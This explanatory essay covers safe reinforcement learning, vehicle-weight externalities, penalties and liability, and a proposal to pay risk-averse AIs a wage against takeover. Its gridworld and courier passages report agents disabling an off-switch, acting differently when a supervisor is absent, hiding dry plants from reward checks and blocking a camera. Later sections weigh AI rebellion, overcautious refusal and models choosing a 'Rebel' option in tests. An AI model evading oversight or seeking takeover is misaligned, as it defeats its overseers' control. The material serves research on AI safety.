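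Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%, and they estimated the total external cost at $136 billion a year. Their working paper, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), used data on 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions in eight US states. After adjusting for drivers' characteristics, they found that an extra 1,000 pounds raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by about 0.10 percentage points and lowered it in the heavier vehicle by about the same amount. Because the extra weight mostly shifts risk from one vehicle to the other, they expect a lighter fleet to change total deaths little, and see the main waste in the cost of building and running heavier vehicles.

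The evidence is against the idea that heavier vehicles are linked to more deaths only because dangerous drivers choose them. Weight did not predict deaths when two vehicles of equal weight collided, and the effect persisted when comparing vehicles of the same make and model. It was also similar when Anderson and Auffhammer used only the weight differences due to the number of people in the striking vehicle. The driver bears little of the external loss, because liability generally requires negligence and few drivers could pay for a death.

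Electric cars are about 20% heavier than comparable gasoline cars. Lin, Tang and van Ommeren (2026), in *Electric vehicles reduce driver injury severity but increase risk*, studied more than 300,000 two-vehicle collisions in California. Driving an electric car reduced the driver's risk of serious injury or death by 18% and raised the other driver's by 13%. Both effects disappeared once they controlled for weight. The 13% estimate is fairly imprecise, and in absolute terms the driver's risk fell by more (0.20 percentage points) than the other driver's rose (0.14). For deaths alone, the driver's risk fell by less (0.04 points) than the other driver's rose (0.09).

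How much extra weight protects a vehicle's driver depends on how heavy the vehicle already is. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US nonprofit founded by insurers, gives figures per million registered vehicle years. For cars lighter than 4,000 pounds, another 500 pounds was associated with 17 fewer deaths among their own drivers and at most one more among drivers of the cars they hit. For pickups above that weight, it was associated with at most one fewer death among their own drivers and seven more among drivers of the cars they hit. Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, the study behind these figures, concludes that the protective benefit levels off at about 4,000 pounds. Buyers of the heaviest pickups therefore put others at risk while gaining almost no safety themselves.

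Even where a heavier vehicle protects its owner, it can raise or lower total harm. White's working paper illustrates this with a town that has ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if one is light and the other heavy. The annual total is $150 when all vehicles are light. It rises to $190 when 40% are heavy, then falls to $100 when all are. A real town never reaches that last stage because some of its road users are pedestrians and cyclists, who remain light.

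These studies measure the effects of vehicle weight but not people's reasons for buying heavier vehicles. Scott (2022), in *Pounds That Save*, studied the motive by comparing households near somebody who had died in a crash with households near somebody who had survived a crash that killed another person. Who dies in a fatal crash is partly a matter of chance. The neighbors of those who died later bought significantly larger vehicles, which suggests that fear for their own safety influenced the choice. This does not show that they were risk-averse in the technical sense, because extra weight lowers a driver's expected loss as well as the chance of a disaster, so a risk-neutral driver would also pay something for it. The courier is a clearer case of risk aversion, since it accepts a lower mean return to eliminate its private risk.

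Better information about their own risk can lead people to shift more harm onto others. US crash-test ratings compare vehicles only with others of similar weight. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) estimated what would happen if the ratings counted weight and so described buyers' own danger more accurately. For every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle on the road, buyers would choose vehicles about 7 pounds heavier, and the change could immediately cost up to $215 million in additional traffic deaths. Duong and Scott note that there is very limited evidence of such a feedback loop in practice, and their estimates are for a hypothetical rating.

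## Safe for the agent or safe for others: two meanings in reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, the field that trains cautious agents, use "safe" for two aims. One is to protect the agent, either the machine itself or the reward it collects. The other is to protect people and surroundings from the agent. The footpath is the courier robot's safest good route by the first standard, since it returns 8 on every trip. It is also the worst of the three routes by the second standard, since the robot injures a pedestrian there on one trip in fifty.

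### Protecting the agent

The first aim, safety for the agent, appears throughout García and Fernández's survey, whose classification later reviews still use. They introduce the subject with situations where "the safety of the agent is particularly important", such as work with expensive robots. They add that risk need not be physical. In many of the studies they cover, risk means that even the best policy can earn a low return on some runs by chance.

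They sort objectives that allow for risk into four groups, and only two of these have room for anyone but the agent.

Under the worst-case criterion, the agent maximizes the lowest return that could occur. In an example from Heger (1994), one policy averages 311 but can fall to 44, while another always returns 310. A risk-neutral agent picks the first because its average is higher, and a worst-case agent picks the second. In a variant, the agent picks the policy that does best under the worst of several possible models of the environment. Both versions depend only on the return, so they leave out harm to others unless the reward already includes it. The same is true of the criteria that García and Fernández label "other", which borrow measures from finance such as value at risk, the return below which a set fraction of outcomes falls.

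The risk-sensitive group contains exponential utility and objectives of the form

E(R) − βω,

where E(R) is the expected return, ω is some measure of risk and β sets its weight. With variance as ω, this is the variance penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki, in 2005, instead used the probability that a run ends in an error state, a situation that the designer marks as unacceptable. García and Fernández mention helicopter crashes and bankruptcies as examples, but a designer can mark an injury to a pedestrian just as easily.

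The choice of error states determines whom the courier's caution protects. If the only error is a missed delivery, the main road scores 9 − 0.1β, and the courier moves to the footpath once β exceeds 10. If the only error is an injury, the footpath scores 8 − 0.02β, and the courier stays on the main road at every β. With the main road closed, it takes the side street once β exceeds 50. If both count as errors under the same β, the courier takes the main road up to β = 12.5, the footpath from 12.5 to 50, and the side street above 50. It moves to the footpath, where it can injure someone, because it treats a missed delivery and an injury as equally bad and the main road produces five times as many errors.

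Under the constrained criterion, the agent maximizes expected return while keeping certain other quantities within limits. These limits need not concern what happens to the agent. But García and Fernández describe the limited quantity as a function related to the return, and their typical examples are a minimum expected return, a maximum variance of the return, and a requirement that the agent can always get back to where it started. An exception among their examples is a tax-collection system that Abe and colleagues built for New York State, which had to respect legal, business and resource constraints. Legal limits on tax collection can protect people other than the agent, such as taxpayers.

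### Protecting everyone else

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by their cause. In one class, which includes side effects, the designer has written down the wrong objective, so even perfect learning with unlimited data would lead to harm. In another, the objective is correct but the agent has too little experience, or poor training data, to act on it well. This class includes safe exploration, the problem of avoiding disasters while learning. Their imaginary office-cleaning robot has both problems. It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and more practice would not stop it. It might also put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop, but it would not do this if it had the right objective and knew the consequences.

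"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses risk-sensitive objectives, including worst-case and variance-penalized ones, under safe exploration. This placement agrees with the indifference result, since a risk measure may help an agent with the right objective and uncertain knowledge, but it adds nothing to the objective. However, the paper's categories do not exactly separate harm to the agent from harm to others, because a helicopter that is still learning can damage someone's property as well as itself.

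In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built tests around a similar division. Their environments are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which the agent moves one cell at a time. In several of them, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point per step. The agent observes this reward, but the researchers also score it with a performance function that it never observes, which represents what people actually want from it.

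If the two functions are identical, Leike and colleagues call the task a robustness problem. The agent has the right objective and must pursue it despite difficulties, such as a lava lake whose edges have moved since training. If the functions differ, they call it a specification problem, and an agent can maximize its reward perfectly and still behave badly. The hidden function makes omitted harms measurable by subtracting points for damage that the reward doesn't count.

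Leike and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge an agent by a standard it cannot see, because designers of real systems will often leave something out of the reward. They add that an agent could still do well by generally preferring reversible actions or by asking people for feedback. They don't blame the agents for failing, which were not designed for such problems.

### The island and the box

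Two of the environments show the two meanings of "safe" separately. In the island environment, a robot must reach a goal without touching the water around it. The robot isn't waterproof, so entering the water breaks it, ends the run and forfeits the 50 points. It receives its distance from the nearest water as a signal, and it should stay dry even while learning. In the box environment, which Krakovna and colleagues later used in the experiment described earlier, the agent can reach its goal sooner by pushing a box where nobody can retrieve it. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall, but the reward includes neither penalty.

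Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In the island environment, both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither could use the distance signal. In the box environment, both earned high rewards but scored badly on performance. Unlucky training does not explain this result, because the researchers had discarded the worst quarter of their 20 training runs. Rainbow scored badly even though it contains a distributional critic.

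These scores are for algorithms from 2017. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) still call safe exploration, the island's problem, a fundamental challenge, but they present a method that aims to keep an agent within its constraints throughout learning. The agent's plans must satisfy the constraints under every model in a sampled set of models of how the world might respond. They report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on robot hardware.

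The incentives differ in the same way for older and newer algorithms. An agent collects more reward if it stays out of the water, so Leike and colleagues argue that any agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem. A faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. A better learner would therefore enter the water less often on the island, and it might push the box into the corner more reliably. Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should prioritize specification problems over robustness problems.

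In their off-switch environment, caution about the return even gives an agent more reason to endanger other people. A robot crossing a warehouse passes a cell where, half the time, an interruption stops it to keep it from colliding with workers. It then stands still until the run ends after 100 steps, losing a point per step. By taking a slightly longer route, it can press a button that disables the interruption and so removes the workers' protection. A2C learned to press the button, although it only maximizes average reward. A risk-averse agent would have a stronger motive. Without the button, half of its runs return −100, so its CVaR at 10% is −100, and pressing the button raises that figure about twice as much as it raises the average.

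### Who counts in the definitions

Later reviews show how much of the field's attention goes to the agent. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers published from 2017 to 2022. They describe safe reinforcement learning as calculating the risk that an action poses to the agent. In the 72 papers they found 178 risk factors, by which they mean dangerous or undesirable features of a task, and they recorded who or what each one mainly affects:

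| Main target | Risk factors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 148 | 83% |
| Other acting entities, such as people or robots | 10 | 6% |
| Objects or the environment | 20 | 11% |

The 20 environmental factors came from only four papers. The count probably understates harm to others, because each factor was assigned only one target. A crash that wrecks a self-driving car and kills somebody in another vehicle can be counted only once.

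Their formal definition also links risk to the agent's objective. An outcome counts as a "domain risk" only if the same action in the same situation could have led to an outcome with higher utility, which they define as the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. If that value is the courier's expected return, an injury on the footpath is not a domain risk, since the robot earns the same with or without it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues write that harm to an entity important to the agent should show up as a loss of utility, but whether it does depends on the designer.

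Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect five definitions of safety, and these disagree about the footpath:

- A dictionary definition covers being protected from danger and being unlikely to cause it. The second half rules out the footpath.
- An encyclopedia definition speaks of protection from harm, or of controlling recognized dangers to an acceptable level. The footpath could pass or fail, depending on whose danger one has in mind.
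- Under a third definition, people label situations as safe or unsafe, and a safe agent never reaches an unsafe one. The verdict depends on whether anybody labels an injured pedestrian.
- A fourth calls an agent safe if it acts, reasons and generalizes in accordance with human desires, which presumably excludes injuring pedestrians.
- A fifth requires that the agent can get back to every situation it has visited. If a situation includes the pedestrian's health, a lasting injury violates this. If it includes only the robot's position, the courier just drives home.

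Gu and colleagues treat the safety of the agent, of people and of the environment as separate concerns, and write that a state or action may be unsafe for the robot or for elements of its environment.

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) call the term "heavily overloaded" and distinguish four meanings: consistent performance, respect for constraints, alignment with the true objective, and acceptance of human intervention. They place García and Fernández's definition under the first two. Their own definition adds the other two because, they argue, no algorithm, however good, can make an agent safe if its objective is wrong. The footpath courier performs consistently and violates no constraints, since none covers injuries, so it is unsafe only in the third sense.

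In the most recent surveys and textbooks, "safe" usually means that the agent respects constraints. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximizing reward while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment, and treats reward specification as a complementary problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise focuses its safety chapter on hard constraints and cost budgets.

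A constraint can protect the agent or anyone else. In examples from Kushwaha and colleagues, a torque limit protects a robot's hardware, a dose limit protects a patient, and a cap on the probability of bankruptcy protects an investor. The torque and dose limits must hold at every step, while the bankruptcy cap limits the chance of failure over the whole run. Both kinds of constraint work the same way no matter who would be hurt, so whom a "safe" agent protects depends on what its designers chose to limit.

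### What current benchmarks count as unsafe

Benchmarks, the standard tasks on which researchers compare algorithms, make that choice concrete. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym, an earlier suite in which simulated robots move among obstacles. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) consists of six tasks built on the video game Doom, where the agent sees only what a player would see. The *HASARD* paper also describes Safe-Control-Gym, a suite of control tasks such as flying a small drone, and CARLA, a driving simulator that researchers have adapted for safety research. Designers rarely say who is harmed, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of the events.

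| Benchmark | Event that counts as unsafe | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds, island | The robot enters the water | The robot |
| AI Safety Gridworlds, box | The box ends up against a wall or in a corner | Whoever needs the box |
| Safety-Gymnasium, hazards and speed limits | The robot enters a risky area or moves too fast | Unstated, most naturally the robot |
| Safety-Gymnasium, vases and "gremlins" | The robot touches or shifts a fragile object, or touches a moving one | The object's owner, or whomever the moving object represents |
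| HASARD, four tasks | The agent falls, stands on lava, picks up poison or carries too much | The agent |
| HASARD, *Collateral Damage* | The agent's rockets hit neutral characters | Others |
| HASARD, *Detonator's Dilemma* | An exploding barrel hurts neutral characters or the agent | Others and the agent |
| Safe-Control-Gym | The robot's controls or movements exceed a set limit | Mainly the robot |
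| CARLA, as adapted | The car collides or changes lanes excessively | The car, its occupants and other road users |

Several suites thus mix protecting the agent with protecting others, and their scores can hide this. *Detonator's Dilemma* puts harm to the agent and harm to bystanders into one cost signal with one budget. An agent could halve its cost by standing further from the barrels it shoots, even if it harmed just as many bystanders. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which presents a safe-learning algorithm, also combines all of a task's safety requirements into a single constraint in its experiments. A lower total then shows that the robot caused fewer recorded events, but not whether the robot or others avoided harm.

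Of the benchmarks in the table, only the gridworlds test for harm that the agent gets no signal about. In HASARD and Safety-Gymnasium, the agent receives a cost signal whenever an event on the list occurs, so it could earn a perfect safety score while doing any amount of unlisted damage.

### When the two meanings coincide

A designer might reply that the distinction disappears once the reward includes every harm, because an agent that protects its return then protects everyone. Penalizing unsafe actions in the reward is a common approach to safe reinforcement learning, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). Leike and colleagues agree in principle, writing that the specification problem would disappear if an agent could learn a reward function that matched the performance function.

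The reply works when the harms are few and known. García and Fernández describe a 2009 helicopter control competition in which each crash subtracted a large amount from the agent's reward, so the entry with the highest total had to be one that seldom crashed. If the rules had subtracted as much for hitting a spectator as for hitting the ground, the winner would have had the same reason to avoid both.

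It also requires the penalty to apply whenever the harm occurs, and in two of the gridworlds it does not. In one, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on a forbidden tile, but only when a supervisor is present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut across the tile when the supervisor was away. In the other, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket while the plants dried out. A courier that lost reward only for injuries its camera recorded could likewise learn to disregard injuries off camera or to block the camera.

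Even a complete reward protects people only after the agent has learned from it. García and Fernández point out that methods which estimate the probability of an error state must visit such states repeatedly before they can avoid them. A simulated robot can end up in the water a hundred times without doing any real damage, but if the courier had to learn about pedestrians this way on a real footpath, it would injure people before it learned to avoid them. Designers can move this stage into a simulator if the simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones.

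Finally, a risk measure can ignore a harm even when the reward includes it in full. Even if the 2 units the courier loses for each cyclist it knocks over on the main road were a penalty equal to the injury, the courier that maximizes CVaR at 10% would give the injury no weight, because those trips are never among its worst tenth.

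## Making the agent pay for harm: penalties, liability and forfeited income

The most direct remedy for an omitted harm is to put it into the reward. If the designer subtracts 200 for every injury, injuring a pedestrian lowers the courier's own return, so its caution about that return also covers the risk to pedestrians. Economists call such a penalty a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou, who argued a century ago for taxing activities according to the damage they do to others. The charge depends only on the harm, whereas the loss from a collision that dents the robot depends on how sturdy the robot is.

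With the charge in place, the footpath returns 8 on 98% of trips and −192 on the other 2%. Its mean return falls to 4, against 9 for the main road and 7 for the side street. A courier that maximizes expected return now ranks the routes the same way as someone who counts everybody's gains and losses. The charge doesn't forbid the footpath. If the main road were closed and the side street so slow that it returned only 3, the courier would take the footpath and accept the charge for any injuries. A budget on harm also produces a price, but that price depends on the limit the designer sets, not on an estimate of the damage.

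### How a cautious agent responds to a rare charge

At the original injury rate, the charge also makes the courier that maximizes CVaR at 10% move to the side street, because it lowers the footpath's CVaR from 8 to −32.

But it reacts too strongly when injuries are rarer. Suppose the main road is closed and the courier injures somebody on only 0.2% of footpath trips. Expected harm is then 0.4 per trip, so the footpath's total value to everyone is 7.6, more than the side street's 7. A risk-neutral courier takes the footpath. A CVaR courier gives the charge ten times as much weight, because every charged trip falls within the worst tenth, so it scores the footpath at 4 and takes the side street.

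Exponential utility is far more extreme. With λ = 0.5, the footpath's certainty equivalent is about −180, nearly as bad as a certain injury. This courier would take the footpath only if the chance of injury were below about one in 4 × 10⁴³.

Economists met the same problem with fines. Gary Becker's 1968 work implied that the state should set fines as high as possible, up to an offender's entire wealth, and save money by catching few offenders. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, showed that this advice can fail when people are risk-averse, because rare, enormous fines expose them to risk they dislike and deter some acts whose benefits exceed their harm. The exposure to risk may do no harm when a robot bears it, but the excessive deterrence is still wasteful, losing 0.6 per trip in the example.

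A designer who knows the courier's risk measure could reduce the charge to suit it. At α = 10% the right charge is 20 at either injury rate, which equals the collision damage that happened to match the expected harm. But with that charge, a risk-neutral courier would give the injury only a tenth of its proper weight.

Insurance makes a special charge unnecessary. If an insurer pays the 200 and charges a fair premium, equal to the expected cost, the courier faces a small certain loss instead of a rare large one. At the lower injury rate, the premium is 0.4 and the footpath returns 7.6 on every trip, so all three cautious couriers take it. At the original rate, the premium is 4 and the footpath returns 4, so they all avoid it.

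This works only if the premium depends on the route. An insurer that couldn't see where the robot went would have to charge the same amount everywhere, and the courier would go back to the footpath because injuries there would no longer raise its premium. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, compared insurers that can and cannot observe how careful their customers are. He found that insurance changes people's incentives to take care, but that selling it is still socially desirable. With a robot, the designer can act as the insurer by charging it for the predicted harm of each trip instead of the harm that occurs. Somebody then has to estimate the injury rate, and if the estimate is too low, the robot is charged for only part of the harm.

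### Harm that nobody records

If harm is detected only with probability q, the charge has to be the harm divided by q. Jeremy Bentham noted essentially this rule in 1789. Suppose the courier's camera records one injury in ten. At the original injury rate, a charge of 200 then averages only 0.4 per footpath trip, so a risk-neutral courier takes the footpath when the main road is closed. A charge of 2,000 restores the average to 4.

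Caution changes this calculation too. Recorded injuries now occur on 0.2% of trips, so a charge of 200 lowers the CVaR at 10% by 4, which equals the expected harm, and a charge of 2,000 lowers it by 40. Weak detection and strong caution cancel out here because the detection probability q and the CVaR level α are equal. As long as recorded injuries are rare and fall among the worst outcomes, the right charge for a CVaR agent is αH/q, where H is the harm.

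Dividing by q assumes that q is known and that the agent can't change it. In a survey of public law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell list errors, corruption and imperfect knowledge of the chance of punishment among the complications. A larger charge also makes evasion more profitable. A risk-neutral courier that blocks its camera saves 0.4 per footpath trip when the charge is 200, and 4 when the charge is 2,000.

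### Harm larger than the agent can lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Somebody with $30,000 who does $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, and would lose no more if the damage were $1 million. Shavell showed that such injurers take too little care, even when they are liable for every accident they cause. They also have less reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, they would spend seven-tenths of the premium insuring against losses they would never have to pay.

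Suppose the courier can lose at most 10 per injury. It then loses 10 whether the harm is 200 or 20,000. The table shows how the cap and weak detection affect the footpath at the original injury rate, with the main road closed. The side street still returns 7.

| Charge for an injury | Injuries recorded | Footpath's mean return | Footpath's CVaR, worst 10% | Risk-neutral courier takes | CVaR courier takes |
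|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All | 4 | −32 | Side street | Side street |
| 200 | One in ten | 7.6 | 4 | Footpath | Side street |
| 2,000 | One in ten | 4 | −32 | Side street | Side street |
| 10, the most it can lose | All | 7.8 | 6 | Footpath | Side street |
| 10, the most it can lose | One in ten | 7.98 | 7.8 | Footpath | Footpath |

Caution makes up for part of the shortfall. With a cap of 10 and full detection, the CVaR courier still avoids the footpath, although it gives the injury only half its proper weight. In the last row, even the cautious courier injures people. Dividing the penalty by q would not help there, because the courier can't pay even 200, let alone 2,000.

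Compulsory insurance can get around the cap, because the courier can afford a premium of 4 even if it can't pay damages of 200. It would never buy the cover voluntarily, because the footpath has a CVaR of 6 without insurance and returns 4 with it. Shavell later studied both requiring full liability cover and forbidding it. Requiring cover works best when insurers can tell how careful their customers are, for the same reason that the courier's premium has to depend on its route.

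Designers of reinforcement learning systems also sometimes cap penalties, by clipping rewards to keep training stable. For example, any reward below −10 might become −10. If an accident that injures one person already reaches that limit, the agent has no reason to prefer it to one that injures twenty.

Ending the run after an accident also limits the agent's loss to what it would have earned in the rest of the run. Suppose the courier has a shift of ten deliveries, the main road is closed, and an injury ends the shift with no other penalty. The footpath earns 1 more than the side street but brings a 2% chance of losing all later deliveries, so a risk-neutral courier takes it whenever those deliveries are worth less than 50. Working backward from the end of the shift shows that the courier takes the side street for the first three deliveries and the footpath for the last seven. On the last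 delivery, an injury would not reduce its earnings at all. In tasks where the agent loses a point for every further step, an accident that ends the run early can even increase its total reward.

The state faces a similar limit when offenders have little money. *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) examines how the state should combine the two punishments. Taking a robot out of service is perhaps the nearest equivalent to prison, but it deters only a robot that expects to earn something by staying in service.

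### An AI with a wage to lose

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want to create that expectation. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they consider future AIs that end up with unintended goals and might try to take over the world. As things stand, such an AI would have little to lose by trying. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs a wage, which the AIs could spend mostly as they liked and would forfeit by rebelling.

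The wage can be small only if the AI is risk-averse. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity, and gave its rebellion even odds, would demand more than half the universe. So Thornley and MacAskill want developers to train AIs toward the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. This is exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, plus a constant that affects no choices. It can never exceed 1, and $394 is enough to bring it to 0.98.

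Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Even if success brings unlimited wealth, the rebellion's expected utility is at most 0.5. Suppose also that the AI sees a 51% chance that humans will honor a promise to pay x dollars for cooperation. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which gives x > 100 ln 51, or about $393.18. A payment of $394 therefore outweighs an even chance of ruling the universe. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, that sum is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

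The result holds only if payment is likelier than successful rebellion. Otherwise, no payment is large enough to outweigh the chance of unlimited wealth. If P is the chance of payment and S is the chance that rebellion succeeds, the payment has to exceed 100 ln(P/(P − S)) dollars. With S at 50%, about $180 is enough when P is 60%, and about $622 when P is 50.1%.

More caution can make an AI less safe. Thornley and MacAskill compare cooperating for the same offer, $394 with 51% probability, with a theft that brings in $10 with 99% probability. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.50 and theft 0.09. At 0.1, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so the AI steals. It switches to theft at a coefficient of about 0.072, above which the chance of getting something matters so much to the AI that the amount hardly matters.

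### Which harms the wage deters

An AI that is certain of a wage worth $394, and would lose everything if caught misbehaving, gets a utility of 0.98 from behaving well. Misconduct with unlimited gains would give it a utility of at most 1 minus the chance of getting caught, so it refuses any misconduct with more than about a 2% chance of detection, however large the gain. For a gain of $1, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 is enough to deter it, which makes the threat more effective than most fines on people.

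These calculations leave out the harm to others. If nobody could detect the misconduct, the AI would do it for a dollar, whether it cost other people $2 or $2 million. The wage would also fail to deter the AI if success were nearly certain. And some harm involves no misconduct. Under the basic deal that Thornley and MacAskill suggest, an AI keeps its wage as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. An AI courier on such a wage could injure a pedestrian on its assigned route and still get paid, unless its employer treated injuries as a breach of the deal.

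One of their training methods does connect pay to reward. In Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, the AI receives real money after each step, in an amount chosen so that the resulting rise in its utility is proportional to the discounted reward. For an agent that starts with nothing and gets a single reward r, the payment is

P = −100 ln(1 − βr),

where β is a scale factor small enough to keep the expression in brackets positive. The expected utility of the pay then ranks policies exactly as the expected return does. Training that raises the return thus also trains the AI to act as though it were risk-averse about money.

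With β = 0.09, a courier paid this way gets about $230 for a return of 10, $127 for a return of 8, and nothing for a traffic jam. The bonus for the main road offsets the courier's caution about money, so it takes the main road, as a risk-neutral courier would. If the reward omits injuries, footpath trips pay $127 whether or not someone is hurt. If the reward subtracts 200 for an injury, the formula produces a fine of about $291. The fine lowers the courier's utility by just enough for the injury to count at its true size, which solves the problem of overreaction. But the fine works only if the reward includes the injury, somebody records it, and the courier has $291 to lose.

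### Objections to the wage

Thornley and MacAskill accept that the wage will not work on AIs that are almost sure a takeover would succeed. They hope that earlier, weaker AIs will take the money and help make the later ones safe. Critics object that a cautious AI might wait until its chances improve, and that the world would miss the warning an early, failed attempt would give. A reply in Forethought's newsletter is that developers could pay an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, which would serve as a warning without the damage. The critics doubt that evidence from a deal would persuade as many people as a failed takeover. They may well be right, but waiting for attempts to fail means accepting a real chance that one succeeds.

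If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, others could try to buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill answer that such an AI cares far more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. An AI that thinks its developer is 51% likely to pay it $394 will turn down a stranger's offer of the whole universe if it thinks the stranger is only 50% likely to deliver. This protects developers with a long record of paying what they promised, but it would work against any developer the AI trusted less than the stranger.

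Another objection is that an employer who pays for results gets work only as good as it can check. This matters most for safety research, where a bad plan may look sound for years. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. They estimate that an AI would need to be offered about $633 if payment comes after five years, the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid, and its alternative is a rebellion with a 50% chance of success. Audits and criticism from other AIs could raise the chance of catching bad work, which is the same q that the camera determines in the courier example.

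The utility function also has an upper limit but no lower limit, so a cautious AI with broader concerns may take extreme measures to avoid a catastrophe. An AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that was very likely to help people because of a tiny risk of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill mention that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. The courier that refuses the footpath at odds of one in 4 × 10⁴³ overreacts in the same way, but with far less at stake. Thornley and MacAskill advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare unless rules and human instructions constrain the AI.

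Fear of catastrophe could also give an AI a reason to take over, since an AI in control could prevent disasters. Thornley and MacAskill work through a case in which a disaster has a 20% chance, and a successful rebellion would prevent it. If rebellion has even odds of success, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of disaster. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI has $394 to spend on softening the disaster. That leaves a 9.8% chance of an unsoftened disaster. Softened disasters are so much less bad that including them raises the total only to the equivalent of a 9.998% chance of an unsoftened one, so the AI just prefers to cooperate. Such a small margin is a good reason to pay the AI much more than the minimum, which they recommend anyway.

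### Does trained caution hold at high stakes?

Developers can't safely rehearse a takeover, so they have to train AIs on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. In July 2026, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked it to choose between gambles with astronomically large prizes. A "Cooperate" option offered a likelier but smaller gain, and a "Rebel" option offered a less likely but much larger one.

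Training on worked examples of risk-averse answers raised the model's rate of cooperation from about 2% to about 70%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations while it ran raised it to 39%. The caution carried over to stakes 98 orders of magnitude larger, but even the best models chose the other option, "Rebel", about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The choices were also hypothetical. "Rebel" was the name of a gamble, and picking it harmed nobody, so the test measured attitudes to risk and not willingness to hurt people.

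In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the desired character instead of training on example choices. They wrote short first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as though those statements were always in their prompt. The training never used the test's format of numbered options with explicit probabilities. When the researchers changed that format, for example by placing the decision inside a larger piece of work, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the test's own format. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

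Two side effects matter for the wage. The largest Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution, and an overcautious AI would steal the $10. All four models also came to prefer sooner rewards more strongly. Dhoot and colleagues measured this with questionnaires, so it may not affect what the models do. But if an AI came to discount the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the wage of 10 cents a day would be worth only about $79 to it, and it would choose the rebellion. There is even less evidence about larger models. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether anyone could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse.

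### Liability for developers

The law can also hold liable the companies that build and run AI systems. They have more to lose than a robot does, but they are still judgment-proof against the largest harms, meaning they could not pay the full damages. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 million a year, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A large enough disaster might also leave no court to hear the case.

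In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages based on the catastrophe the AI risked causing. If a developer's system caused one such accident every two years, about $2 billion in punitive damages each time, on top of ordinary compensation, would cover the expected harm. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

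The main objection is that courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of a thousand or more, and the damages would vary by the same factor. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so the law would also have to change. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, there will have been no smaller case in which to collect damages.

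## Cost budgets and the price they put on harm

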